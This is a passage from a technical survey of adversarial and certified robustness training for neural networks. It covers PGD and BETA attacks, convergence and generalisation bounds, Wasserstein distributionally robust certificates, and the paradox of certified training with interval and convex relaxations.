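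One response is to measure how well each attack has converged. Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, credit Wang and colleagues (2019) with a first-order condition for this purpose. The standard quantity of this kind is

c(x′) = max over u in C(x) of (u − x′) · ∇ₓL(f(x′), t)

This is the most the loss could still increase if it were linear around x′. Under an ℓ∞ limit it equals ε‖∇ₓL‖₁ − (x′ − x) · ∇ₓL, so computing it takes only one extra gradient.

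How small c must be depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is strongly concave in the input, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least μ, then x′ lies within √(c/μ) of the worst input. If the weight gradient also changes by at most K per unit of movement in the input, the training gradient is off by at most K√(c/μ). Halving this bound requires an attack that reduces c to a quarter of its value.

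But strong concavity allows only one peak, and a deep network's loss has many. At the top of any peak, c is zero, even if there is a much higher peak elsewhere in the perturbation set. A small c is therefore good evidence that the attack has finished, but not that it has found the worst input. Mądry and colleagues dealt with local peaks by restricting the adversary to a region where the local peak is the highest point. They argued that the step still makes progress within that region. Their argument doesn't cover the rest of the perturbation set, and it relies on the same faulty corollary unless the peak is unique.

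Even a perfect attack can miss a perturbation that fools the network if it maximises the wrong loss. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the use of cross-entropy as a stand-in for classification error. Cevher gives an example with four classes, the first of which is correct. One perturbation gives the classes probabilities of 0.49, 0.51, 0 and 0, and another gives 0.26, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first perturbation fools the network, but its cross-entropy is 0.71 and the second's is 1.35, so an attack that maximises cross-entropy would return the second.

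Their alternative, BETA (best targeted attack), searches separately for each wrong class, maximising that class's score minus the true class's score, and trains on the input with the largest difference. If the search were exact, it would find a misclassified input whenever one existed. In Cevher's CIFAR-10 results, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack fell from 46.7% at the best checkpoint to 39.9% at the last when training used ten-step PGD, but only from 45.7% to 45.4% when it used BETA. This suggests that the loss used in the attack contributes to robust overfitting. But BETA runs the same kind of local search as PGD, so it can also miss adversarial examples.

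### Convergence in very wide networks

Adversarial training may never converge, even with perfect attacks and a linear classifier. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*. They model training as a game where the classifier and the attacker take turns giving their best response to each other. The game does have a unique equilibrium in pure strategies, and the classifier at that equilibrium is robust.

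Proofs that adversarial training converges use small gradient steps and add conditions on the network or the data. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2019) and *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues, 2020) prove convergence for very wide networks. Mianjy and Arora drop the condition on width and restrict the data instead. In the table, τ is the target accuracy of the result, H is the number of layers, d is the number of input dimensions, n is the number of training examples, and R is how far the weights may move from their starting values.

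| | Network | Attack | Data | What the theorem bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Deep ReLU network, width at least of order R⁹H¹⁶/τ⁷ and d² | Any method that stays in the perturbation set | Overlapping perturbation sets share a label | Training loss under the attack used |
| Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues | Two-layer ReLU network, width polynomial in d and (n/τ)^(1/γ) | Any method that stays within an ℓ2 radius | Training inputs at least a set distance apart | Training loss under the attack used |
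| Mianjy and Arora | Two-layer leaky-ReLU network of any width | PGD with a modified loss, ℓ2 radius ν | Linearly separable with a margin above ν | Expected share of new inputs open to a strong attack |

The two wide-network proofs do not use Danskin's theorem at all. They borrow from online learning, the study of algorithms that face a new loss function at every round, possibly one that an opponent has chosen. The argument has four steps:

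1. A very wide network is nearly linear in its weights as long as they stay close to their random starting values. With the attacked inputs of step k held fixed, the loss L_k is therefore nearly convex in the weights.
2. For nearly convex losses, gradient descent does almost as well on average as any fixed set of weights W\* near the start. The average of L_k(W_k) is at most the average of L_k(W\*) plus τ.
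3. The attacked inputs of every step lie in the perturbation sets, so L_k(W\*) never exceeds the worst-case loss of W\*.
4. If some W\* near the start has a small worst-case loss, the average adversarial loss during training must also be small.

Step 2 allows any sequence of losses, so the attack can switch abruptly from one input to another as the weights change. Gao and colleagues point out that the adversarial loss need not be continuous in the weights.

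That generality also limits the result. Gao and colleagues count ordinary training as a special case, in which the "attack" returns the clean input. In that case, the theorem shows only that the clean training loss becomes small, which doesn't establish robustness. With PGD as the attack, it shows that PGD will fail on the training images at some point during training. The theorem bounds only the loss under the chosen attack, and the worst-case loss could be larger. If the attack always found the worst-case input, the two losses would be equal, and a small enough average would prove the network robust on every training input. But such an attack would be a complete verifier, so the certificate would come from running it, not from the theorem.

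The proofs also require networks far wider than those used in practice. If the hidden constant in the formula of Gao and colleagues were 1, a network with H = 2, R = 1 and τ = 0.1 would need about 650 billion neurons per layer. Their proof that a suitable W\* exists requires a width that grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues replaced this exponential width with a polynomial one by constructing a robust network near the starting weights. They built it from approximate step functions, one around each training input.

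The polynomial depends heavily on how far apart the training inputs are. Its exponent includes 1/γ, where γ can be at most δ(δ − 2ρ) for inputs of length 1 that are at least δ apart and an attack of radius ρ. Random inputs in many dimensions are about 1.22 apart, so ρ = 0.05 gives γ = 1.38 and 1/γ of about 0.7. If the two closest inputs are 0.3 apart, 1/γ is about 17 with the same ρ. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues checked 500 CIFAR-10 images and found few with a very close neighbour. They suggest leaving such images out and counting them as errors.

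A network whose weights barely move learns few new features, and learning features is much of what real networks do. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) cautions that this whole family of proofs may explain why wide networks converge without explaining how networks learn features.

### A guarantee for new inputs

Mianjy and Arora's theorem comes closer to guaranteeing robustness at test time. It covers networks of any width and analyses the PGD attack, whereas the wide-network theorems don't establish how good the attack is. But it requires the data to have some direction v of length 1 that separates the two classes with a margin of at least γ (a different quantity from Zhang's), and the attack radius ν must be smaller than γ.

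They also change the loss that the attack maximizes. Cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^(−z)), is nearly flat when the network is confidently correct. At a margin of z = 5, its slope has magnitude of about 0.007, so an attack that moves in proportion to the gradient barely moves. They instead use −ln(1 + e^z), which has a slope of magnitude 0.993 at that margin. In a two-class problem, both losses fall as the margin rises, so the same input is worst for both, and only the speed of the search differs. They prove that PGD with this loss finds a nearly optimal attack whenever a sufficiently strong one exists.

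Training then needs on the order of 1/((γ − ν)²τ²) steps, each with about ν²/τ attack steps. The number of training steps grows without limit as the attack radius ν approaches the margin γ. At some point in training, the network's expected robust error is at most 2τ. This error is the probability that some attack makes the network wrong by more than a threshold β, after scaling the hidden weights to length 1, so it excludes attacks that flip the answer by less than β.

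The threshold β can be zero only if the leaky ReLU is a straight line, which makes the network linear. Otherwise β must be at least 2ν(1 − α)κ√m, where α is the slope of the leaky ReLU for negative inputs, κ is the size of the fixed output weights and m is the width. Mianjy and Arora show that β can be made arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough κ. But shrinking κ shrinks every output by the same factor, so it changes no decision and leaves the threshold the same relative to the outputs.

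Even if the theorem guaranteed a true robust error of 2%, a network that met the guarantee could still be vulnerable at a particular image, because the guarantee concerns the share of vulnerable inputs and does not identify them. It is also an average over random training samples, so a given trained network could be worse. Distributionally robust training offers a different guarantee, on the average loss when the data distribution shifts. A certificate for one image has to come from the network's weights and that image. In Mianjy and Arora's setting, a certificate is easy to get for the linear classifier v, because an ℓ2 change of size ν can lower its margin by at most ν, which leaves the margin positive on every input. They acknowledge that such data does not require a neural network.

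### From training loss to test loss

Theorems about training loss leave a second gap, between the training inputs and new ones, which shows up in practice as robust overfitting.

Fitting data robustly requires more capacity than fitting it ordinarily. Gao and colleagues measure capacity with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Some network designs can fit any n examples with a VC dimension of order n log n, but a class that can fit any n examples robustly needs a VC dimension of at least order nd, where d is the input dimension (3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image). Classical bounds on test error are informative only when the training examples outnumber the VC dimension, so they cannot explain why robust networks generalise.

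Xing and colleagues (2021) and Xiao and colleagues (2022) studied adversarial training using algorithmic stability, which measures how much one training example can change the result. The analysis compares two copies of a model trained with the same random choices on two data sets of n examples that differ in a single example. If the copies' losses never differ by more than a small amount on any input, the expected gap between training and test loss is at most that amount.

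Suppose the loss is convex and smooth in the weights, and two copies of a model train on sets of n examples that differ in one example. With a small enough learning rate η, a step on a shared example doesn't move the copies further apart. About once in n steps, they train on the example that differs, which adds at most 2ηG to the distance between their weights, where G is the largest possible gradient norm. After T steps, the expected distance is at most 2ηGT/n, and the expected difference in loss is at most 2ηG²T/n, which shrinks as n grows.

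The first part of the argument fails for the worst-case loss, which has kinks even when the underlying loss is smooth. Its gradient jumps wherever the worst input switches. In the linear example, if two copies of the model have first weights of 0.01 and −0.01, the attack moves the first coordinate to −0.6 for one copy and to 0.6 for the other. After a single step on the same training example, the distance between the copies grows from 0.02 to 0.22.

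The size of the jump has a limit. Two inputs in the same perturbation set are at most 2ε apart, so switching between them changes the weight gradient by at most 2εK, with K as defined above. Adding this at every step gives

gap between training and test loss ≤ 2ηTG(G/n + εK)

The first term is the one from ordinary training. The second grows with the attack radius and the length of training, and collecting more data does not reduce it. With n = 50,000, T = 10,000, η = 0.01, G = 1 and εK = 0.01, the first term is 0.004 and the second is 2, far above 0.693, the cross-entropy loss below which a correct answer is guaranteed.

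This is an upper bound, so it does not prove that the gap must be large, and it assumes convexity, which deep networks lack. Still, its form is consistent with robust overfitting, which gets worse with longer training.

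## Distributionally robust training, which yields its own certificate

For a deep network, nobody can guarantee that an attack finds the worst input. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) changes the attacker's problem into one that gradient ascent can solve. This change yields a different kind of guarantee, which bounds a model's average loss when the data distribution shifts.

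### A penalty in place of a limit

PGD lets the attacker move an input anywhere within ε for free, and nowhere beyond that. Sinha and colleagues instead let the attacker move it any distance but charge for the movement. Write ℓ(θ; x) for the loss at input x with weights θ and the label held fixed. The penalised loss at a training input x₀ is

φ(x₀) = max over x of [ℓ(θ; x) − γ‖x − x₀‖²]

A larger γ makes movement more expensive and keeps the attacked input closer to x₀.

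Suppose the loss is smooth, so that its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most S per unit of movement. Along any line, the loss then curves upwards at a rate of at most S, while the penalty curves downwards at a rate of 2γ. If γ is above S/2, the whole expression is strongly concave, with a curvature of at least λ = 2γ − S. Gradient ascent then closes in on its single peak by a constant factor at each step. (The paper gives the condition as γ ≥ S because it assumes only half as much curvature in the cost.)

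A single peak also removes the trouble with Danskin's theorem, because two inputs can't tie for worst. The peak moves smoothly as the weights change, instead of jumping between distant inputs.

### The algorithm and its rate

The training loop differs from PGD training only in the attack, which starts from the training input x₀ and takes gradient ascent steps on ℓ(θ; x) − γ‖x − x₀‖². The weight update then uses the point the attack reaches. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps in their experiments, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, a slowdown similar to that of other adversarial methods.

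Let F be the average penalised loss and ∇F its gradient with respect to the weights. With a suitable constant learning rate, T steps give

average of E‖∇F‖² ≤ σ√(8BΔ/T) + 2K²ε/λ

Here Δ is how far F starts above its minimum, σ² bounds the variance of the gradients, and B bounds how fast ∇F can change. K is the most the weight gradient can change per unit change in the input, and ε is now the error left by the inner ascent. The first term shrinks as 1/√T, the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a smooth non-convex loss. The second doesn't shrink with more training, but a more accurate ascent reduces it. Both terms grow as γ falls towards S/2, since B contains a term in 1/λ. The theorem guarantees only a point where the gradient is small, which may not be the best set of weights.

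### Deriving the certificate

The certificate covers every distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original one. Wasserstein distance here means the smallest average squared distance that inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. With ρ = 0.01, every input can move by 0.1, or one input in a hundred can move by 1.

Let P₀ be the true distribution and P any distribution within ρ of it.

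1. The cheapest way to turn P₀ into P pairs each input x from P with an input x₀ from P₀. The average of ‖x − x₀‖² over these pairs is at most ρ.
2. φ(x₀) is a maximum, so ℓ(θ; x) − γ‖x − x₀‖² ≤ φ(x₀) for every pair. Rearranged, ℓ(θ; x) ≤ γ‖x − x₀‖² + φ(x₀).
3. Averaging over the pairs shows that the average loss under P is at most γρ plus the average of φ under P₀.
4. P₀ is unknown, so the average over n training inputs takes its place, at the cost of a sampling term:

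average loss under P ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φ(xᵢ) + sampling term

If the loss is bounded, this holds with a chosen high probability for all weights, all ρ and all γ at once. Anyone can therefore wait until after training to pick the γ that gives the lowest bound. For the best γ, steps 1 to 3 do not loosen the bound, and it equals the worst-case average loss.

None of the four steps needs a smooth loss, but smoothness matters for computing φ. If the ascent stops at a local maximum below the global one, the computed φ is too small and the certificate may be false. Under strong concavity, the shortfall is at most g²/(2λ), where g is the length of the gradient at the stopping point. This bound allows an attack, which normally gives only a lower bound on the loss, to be used as part of a proof.

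The sampling term is a serious weakness. It grows roughly with √(d/n), where d is the number of weights and n is the number of training images. For a million weights and 60,000 images, that is about 4 before any constants, far above the certification threshold of 0.693. Sinha and colleagues concede that the term may be too large for security-critical uses. They suggest applying steps 1 to 3 to a test set instead, which removes the term, but the resulting certificate covers only shifted versions of those test inputs.

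### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a model is a single number θ, with loss (x − θ)². If θ = 0 and the data are x = 1 and x = 2, the average loss is 2.5. The loss has S = 2, so γ must exceed 1. At γ = 1 or below, the attacker's gain grows without limit as x moves farther away, so φ is infinite.

With γ = 3, the peak is 1.5 times as far from θ as x₀ is, so the attack moves 1 to 1.5 and 2 to 3. Starting from 2, gradient ascent with a step size of 0.1 visits 2.4, 2.64 and 2.78, and is within 0.0005 of 3 after 15 steps. The penalised losses are 2.25 − 3(0.25) = 1.5 and 9 − 3(1) = 6, which average 3.75. The certificate is therefore 3ρ + 3.75.

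| Budget ρ | 0.1 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificate with γ = 3 | 4.05 | 5.625 | 11.25 |
| True worst-case average loss | 3.60 | 5.625 | 10.00 |
| Best γ for this budget | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The certificate is exact at ρ = 0.625, the average squared distance that the attack moved the two inputs. For smaller or larger ρ, it is valid but loose. An attacker who had to move both inputs by the same distance, √0.625 = 0.79, would reach an average loss of 5.50. The distributional attacker reaches a higher loss by moving the input whose loss rises faster farther than the other.

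Training moves θ to 1.5, the mean of the data, which lowers the γ = 3 certificate at ρ = 0.1 from 4.05 to 0.675. Ordinary training would end at the same θ, because the penalised loss here is 1.5 times the clean loss. In a network with hidden layers, the two losses generally have different minima.

### What the experiments found

Sinha and colleagues first trained a tiny network to separate points near the centre of a plane from points further out, with a wide gap between the classes. They compared ReLUs with ELUs, which are smooth versions of ReLUs. With ELUs and γ = 2, their method produced an evenly rounded boundary, pushed outwards from the more common inner class. With ReLUs, the boundary was still lopsided. The certificate for the ELU network almost matched the estimated worst-case test loss near the robustness level reached in training, though the plot leaves out the sampling term.

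On MNIST, every method compared had at least 99% clean accuracy. Under small PGD attacks, the distributionally robust network made fewer errors than networks trained on FGSM or PGD examples, even when the attack used the ℓ∞ norm and training had used ℓ2. The certificate again stayed above the estimated worst-case loss. But the inner problem was strongly concave for only 98% of the training images, and the suggested check for concavity is approximate because it looks at second derivatives only at the training inputs, and the curvature may differ elsewhere. The MNIST curve is therefore good evidence that the bound works, but not a complete proof.

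They also tried the idea in a simulation where an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. During training, they replaced each next state with a penalised worst case. They then changed the physics and counted how many steps the pole stayed up, to a maximum of 400.

| Test conditions | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
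|---|---|---|
| As in training | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Pole twice as heavy | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Pole half as long | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Gravity five times as strong | 189.8 | 398.5 |

The robust agent had not been trained on these changes, so this is a fair test of robustness to a shifted environment. But the results come from simulated episodes and do not provide a certificate.

### Smooth activations and small perturbations

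The theory excludes ReLU networks because their gradients are discontinuous. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (Yang, Xiang and colleagues, 2020) avoids this restriction by adding Gaussian noise to the input and averaging the loss over the noise. If the loss lies between 0 and M and the noise has standard deviation σ, the averaged loss is smooth with constant S = 2M/σ², regardless of the activation functions. The same certificate and 1/√T rate then apply to the noisy classifier.

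The lemma doesn't guarantee concavity at the settings used for CIFAR-10, σ = 0.1 and γ = 1.5. Even with M = 1, its formula gives S = 200, which guarantees concavity only for γ above 100. The real curvature may be much lower, but the lemma doesn't show that. The accuracy results look strong, with 66.9% under a 20-step PGD attack of ℓ2 radius 0.92, against 50.4% for TRADES. However, the PGD-trained baseline scored just 0.9%, which suggests that the comparison wasn't well matched.

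Large perturbations require a small γ, which is a problem even for smooth networks. When Sinha and colleagues halved γ on MNIST, the inner problem stopped being strongly concave for over 10% of the images. They describe the method in this regime as just another heuristic, and it did worse than PGD training against large attacks, especially in the ℓ∞ norm. Training with an ℓ∞ cost doesn't solve this, because the squared ℓ∞ distance depends only on the largest change, so it adds no curvature in the other coordinates and the concavity argument fails.

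A fixed γ also gives no direct control over ρ. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) instead choose the budget ρ first, then use the size of the loss's input gradients to estimate how fast the worst-case loss rises with ρ. The loss only has to be Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance the input moves, so the network can use ReLUs. But the estimate is accurate only for very small budgets, and it can't serve as a certificate because it can fall below the true worst-case loss. In the one-dimensional example at ρ = 0.625, it gives 5.0, while the true value is 5.625.

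Distributional attacks are still useful for training. In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five robust CIFAR-10 networks against them for up to 20 epochs. The original TRADES network had 57.1% accuracy when each image could change by up to 8/255, but only 43.0% when the attacker could divide the same budget unevenly across images. Fine-tuning raised these accuracies to 60.0% and 50.5%. All five networks improved against the distributional attack, but the three originally trained on extra data lost between 1.4 and 3.1 points against the attack with a fixed limit per image.

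*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) gives a true upper bound on the rise in average loss. The bound holds for any budget and does not require the loss to be smooth or Lipschitz. Let Δ(t) be the most that the loss can rise when any one data point moves by up to t. The bound is the height at ρ of the lowest concave curve that lies on or above the plot of Δ against t². It holds because the average of a concave function is never more than the function's value at the average. In the one-dimensional example at ρ = 0.625, the bound is 6.29, which is looser than the exact 5.625 because it treats every input like the most sensitive one.

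Computing Δ exactly is usually intractable for a deep network, so Chu bounds it one layer at a time and feeds each layer's bound into the next. In a regression experiment, this gave a tighter bound than the Lipschitz constant. The method certifies a trained network but doesn't make the inner maximisation of training any easier.

Other work has improved the sampling term. *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) proves that the robust training objective is, with high probability, an upper bound on the true average loss, and its guarantee avoids the curse of dimensionality. *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (2024) extends such results to nonsmooth losses, including those of ReLU networks. Both papers' guarantees apply to the exact objective, which an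 attack on a ReLU network may underestimate.

### An average is not a certificate for one input

A bound on the average loss limits how many inputs can be vulnerable, though it can't show that a particular input is safe. On a test set, the bound applies to the average of the worst-case losses within distance √ρ of each input, and every vulnerable input contributes at least 0.693 to that average. A bound of 0.07 would therefore mean that at most about 10% of the test inputs are vulnerable.

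In principle, step 2 of the derivation could give an ordinary certificate for individual inputs. If γρ + φ(x₀) is below 0.693 for an input, no change of length up to √ρ can make the model misclassify it. Sinha and colleagues report average losses and error rates under attack, not the share of images that would pass this test, so their results can't be compared with certified accuracies.

A lower average worst-case loss does not always mean a more robust classifier. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that, for cross-entropy, a classifier with almost no robust accuracy can have a lower average worst-case loss than one with perfect robust accuracy. For example, suppose one two-class model classifies every point in every perturbation set correctly, but its worst-case margin is only 0.001 on each input. Its average worst-case loss is 0.693. A second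 model is wrong by 0.001 in the worst case on 99% of inputs and correct with extreme confidence on the remaining 1%, and its average is 0.687. Le and colleagues also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks where, under attack, the one with fewer errors had the higher cross-entropy.

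## Why resisting attacks does not make a network provable

A verifier may certify one network but fail to certify another that computes the same function. Suppose the margin of the true class is y = 1 + ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where the output layer adds one hidden neuron and subtracts another with the same value, so the margin is always 1. For x in [−2, 2], each ReLU has the range [0, 2], so IBP returns 1 + [0, 2] − [0, 2] = [−1, 3] and cannot certify the input because the lower bound is negative. Setting both output weights to zero leaves the function unchanged, but IBP then returns exactly 1 and certifies the input.

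The adversarial loss is 0.31 for both networks, whichever attack is used, but the verified loss is 1.31 for the network with cancelling neurons and 0.31 for the other.

Training on the adversarial loss does not close this gap. Suppose it adjusts only the output weights a and b, which start at 1 and −1. Both neurons output the same value, so the loss has the same gradient with respect to a and b, and every step moves them by the same amount. The difference a − b therefore stays at 2. The IBP range has width 2|a| + 2|b|, which is at least 2|a − b| = 4. This is its starting width, so adversarial training can never narrow it. One step on the verified loss, with a learning rate of 0.5, moves b to −0.27 and leaves a unchanged. This raises the IBP lower bound from −1 to 0.46, which certifies the input.

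Training a real network also changes its hidden weights, which breaks the symmetry. But the adversarial loss depends only on the network's outputs at particular points, so tighter bounds do not directly lower it. Any tightening is a side effect, for example through the local linearity that multi-step attacks encourage.

*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) gives a similar pair of networks. Both compute a ramp that falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Over that interval, IBP returns [0, 1.5] for one and the exact range, [0, 1], for the other.

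### Tighter relaxations of a ReLU

IBP is the crudest of the convex relaxations, which replace the bent graph of a ReLU with a simpler region that contains it. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2021) describes several in a common framework. Most bound the ReLU with sloping lines, which lets them track how neurons depend on the same inputs. The table below gives the limits for a ReLU whose input v lies in [−2, 2]. The last column applies them to the network with cancelling neurons, whose true margin is 1.

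| Relaxation | Lower limit on ReLU(v) | Upper limit on ReLU(v) | Lower bound on the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| CROWN, also called DeepPoly | 0 | v/2 + 1 | −1 |
| DeepZ | v/2 | v/2 + 1 | 0 |
| Triangle | the larger of 0 and v | v/2 + 1 | 0 |

None of them certifies the input, because a certificate needs a bound above 0. The triangle is the tightest possible region for a single neuron, but it still fails because it lets the two neurons take different values at the same x.

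### How interval error grows with width and depth

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, measure the error of IBP with propagation tightness, the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the IBP range. A tightness of 1 means that IBP is exact. Most of their theorems concern deep linear networks, which stack weight matrices with no ReLUs in between. If every input can move by ε, the half-widths of the output ranges are the row sums of these matrices, multiplied by ε:

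exact: |W_L ⋯ W₂W₁|

IBP: |W_L| ⋯ |W₂||W₁|

The exact formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative paths through the network can cancel, while IBP takes absolute values first, which prevents any cancellation. At a positive x, the network with cancelling neurons has one path of weight 1 and one of weight −1, so its tightness is 0.

For two layers with independent, zero-mean Gaussian weights and d hidden neurons, the tightness, which is the expected width of the true range divided by that of the IBP range, is about √(π/(2d)). It falls as d grows because the typical size of a sum of d random terms grows like √d, since many of them cancel, while the sum of their absolute values grows like d. With 500 hidden neurons, the tightness is 0.056, so the IBP range is about 18 times as wide as the true range.

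The error compounds with depth, because the tightness of L layers is at most the two-layer value raised to the power ⌊L/2⌋. Six layers with 500 neurons each would have a tightness of at most 0.00018, which makes the computed range more than 5,000 times too wide. Smaller initial weights do not help, because they shrink the computed range and the true range by the same factor.

These results describe networks before training. IBP is exact for a trained two-layer linear network only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. When no weight is zero, the signs in one row and one column of the d × d product matrix determine all the others, so only 19 of the 100 signs in a 10 × 10 matrix are free to vary. Mao and colleagues suggest that this restriction explains why networks trained with IBP are less accurate on clean inputs.

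They also prove that IBP training favours tightness, under strong assumptions. They assume that the network is linear, that its tightness is the same for every input and output, and that the exact ranges respond much less to changes in the weights than the IBP ranges do. A factor of 1 + 4M is enough, where M is the furthest any output can move per unit of input change. Under these assumptions, the part of the IBP gradient that comes from the perturbation never reduces tightness. The theorem does not establish how far tightness rises, or whether training reaches a good network.

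For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues measure tightness for perturbations so small that no neuron switches on or off. On a small MNIST network, this measure came within 0.5% of the exact tightness for ε up to 0.05. A four-layer CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD at ε = 2/255 had a tightness of 0.001, and one trained with IBP had 0.803. At ε = 8/255, the figures were 0.007 and 0.977. PGD training therefore left the IBP ranges over a hundred times too wide even at the larger radius.

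However, a network doesn't need high tightness to be certified if the verifier is stronger than IBP. On the same architecture at 2/255, a network trained with attacks and a weak IBP penalty had a tightness of only 0.033 but a higher certified accuracy than the IBP-trained network (62.0% against 51.3%). At 8/255, the IBP-trained network had the higher certified accuracy (31.0% against 27.9%).

Width has opposite effects before and after training. Wider layers make IBP bounds less tight at the start, but narrow layers also make IBP imprecise. Mao and colleagues consider data that vary in only k directions, which a linear layer of width k can compress and restore perfectly. With k = 100, a very large number of input dimensions and randomly oriented data, the restored perturbation box is about 8 times as wide as the original under exact analysis and 64 times as wide under IBP. In their CIFAR-10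 experiments with IBP training, wider networks had higher certified accuracy on the training set, while extra depth stopped helping after seven layers.

### Unstable ReLUs and the number of cases

A complete verifier can certify the network with cancelling neurons by splitting once on the sign of x, because the two neurons share an input. In a real network, one split rarely fixes the state of both neurons in a pair, so each unstable ReLU can double the number of cases.

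Loose bounds also make a network harder to verify. A verifier has to treat a neuron as unstable whenever its computed input range contains zero, even if its true range does not. For an unstable neuron, the upper line of the relaxation lies up to −lu/(u − l) above the ReLU, where l and u are the ends of the computed range. For a range of [−r, r], that maximum gap is r/2. Wider ranges in one layer therefore produce larger errors, which widen the ranges in the next layer and make more of them contain zero.

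Mao and colleagues put the share of unstable neurons at about 1% for the networks and radii usual in certified training. In a network of 10,000 neurons, that is 100 unstable neurons and up to 10³⁰ cases. If 10% were unstable, there would be up to 10³⁰¹ cases. Branch and bound can discard many of these cases early, but only if its relaxations are tight enough. The adversarial loss does not push neurons away from zero across the perturbation set.

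### The paradox of certified training

Training on tighter bounds often produces networks that are harder to certify, although we would expect the opposite if loose bounds were the problem. Jovanović and colleagues call this the paradox of certified training. They trained the same convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.3 with five relaxations, then certified each network with the relaxation used to train it. Here tightness is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius on an ordinarily trained network, so a higher value means a tighter relaxation.

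| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% |

Even the lowest of these is far above the 11.9% that CROWN certified for a PGD-trained network.

In at least one case, that of hBox, gradient descent must have failed to find the best weights. hBox handles linear layers exactly and uses intervals only at unstable ReLUs, so it certifies everything that IBP does. Jovanović and colleagues point out that the best possible weights for hBox must therefore do at least as well as the best for IBP. No such ordering has been proven for the other relaxations, although experiments show a consistent one.

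**Discontinuity.** CROWN picks its lower limit on an unstable ReLU by comparing the two ends of the ReLU's input range, so its bound can jump when a change in the weights changes that choice. In the network y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, x lies in [−1, 1] and w is the only weight. For w between −1 and 0, CROWN uses the limit ReLU(v) ≥ 0 and gets a lower bound of 1, which is exact. Just above w = 0, it switches to ReLU(v) ≥ v, and the bound drops to w. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 and has a slope of +1, so training raises w, even though lowering w past zero would raise the bound to 1. IBP gives a bound of 1 for all these values of w.

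The loss from hBox also jumps. The expression ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w) is always zero, but the lower bound hBox computes for it falls towards −2 as w approaches 1, then jumps to the exact value of 0 once both neurons are certain to be on. When w is below the jump, the gradient points away from it.

**Sensitivity.** The sloping lines depend on the ratio u/(u − l), so a change in the first layer's weights passes through a ratio at every later ReLU. Jovanović and colleagues express the output bounds as a ratio of polynomials in the size of that change and measure sensitivity by the highest possible degree. For IBP, the bound is piecewise linear and the degree is 1. For DeepZ or CROWN, a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons can reach a degree of 60,000. High-degree functions can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck. The degree is an upper limit, so the loss may be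 less complicated than it suggests.

The best evidence that jumps matter comes from a controlled experiment in which Jovanović and colleagues widened the IBP ranges before each ReLU, either by a constant amount or by an amount that jumped as the range moved. The jumping version was always tighter. With widening of up to 1, the constant version gave 80.0% certified accuracy on MNIST. The jumping version gave 81.8% with few jumps but 57.0% with a thousand times as many, so tightness helped until the jumps became too frequent.

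The paradox does not always hold. In *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023) found that tighter relaxations did better under ℓ2 perturbations and at small ℓ∞ radii, such as 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

### Smoothing the loss

In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) keep the tight relaxation and smooth the loss surface. They replace the loss at weights θ with its average over nearby weights, drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. They prove that the smoothed loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable if the original does not grow too fast, and that smoothing makes each local optimum less sharp. If the weights are bounded, so is the slope of the smoothed loss.

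In the CROWN example, smoothing with σ = 0.1 changes the slope at w = 0.1 from +1 to −1.58, so training moves w towards the jump. With σ = 0.01, the slope is still +1 because the noise almost never reaches the jump. But too much noise can remove or shift the optimum, and the theorem does not specify which σ to choose.

The first method, PGPE, estimates the smoothed gradient from loss values at randomly perturbed weights, so the estimate reflects jumps in the loss. The table shows certified accuracy for a small convolutional network, with every entry computed by a complete verifier.

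| Data and radius | IBP, ordinary gradient | CROWN, ordinary gradient | CROWN, PGPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 38.95% |
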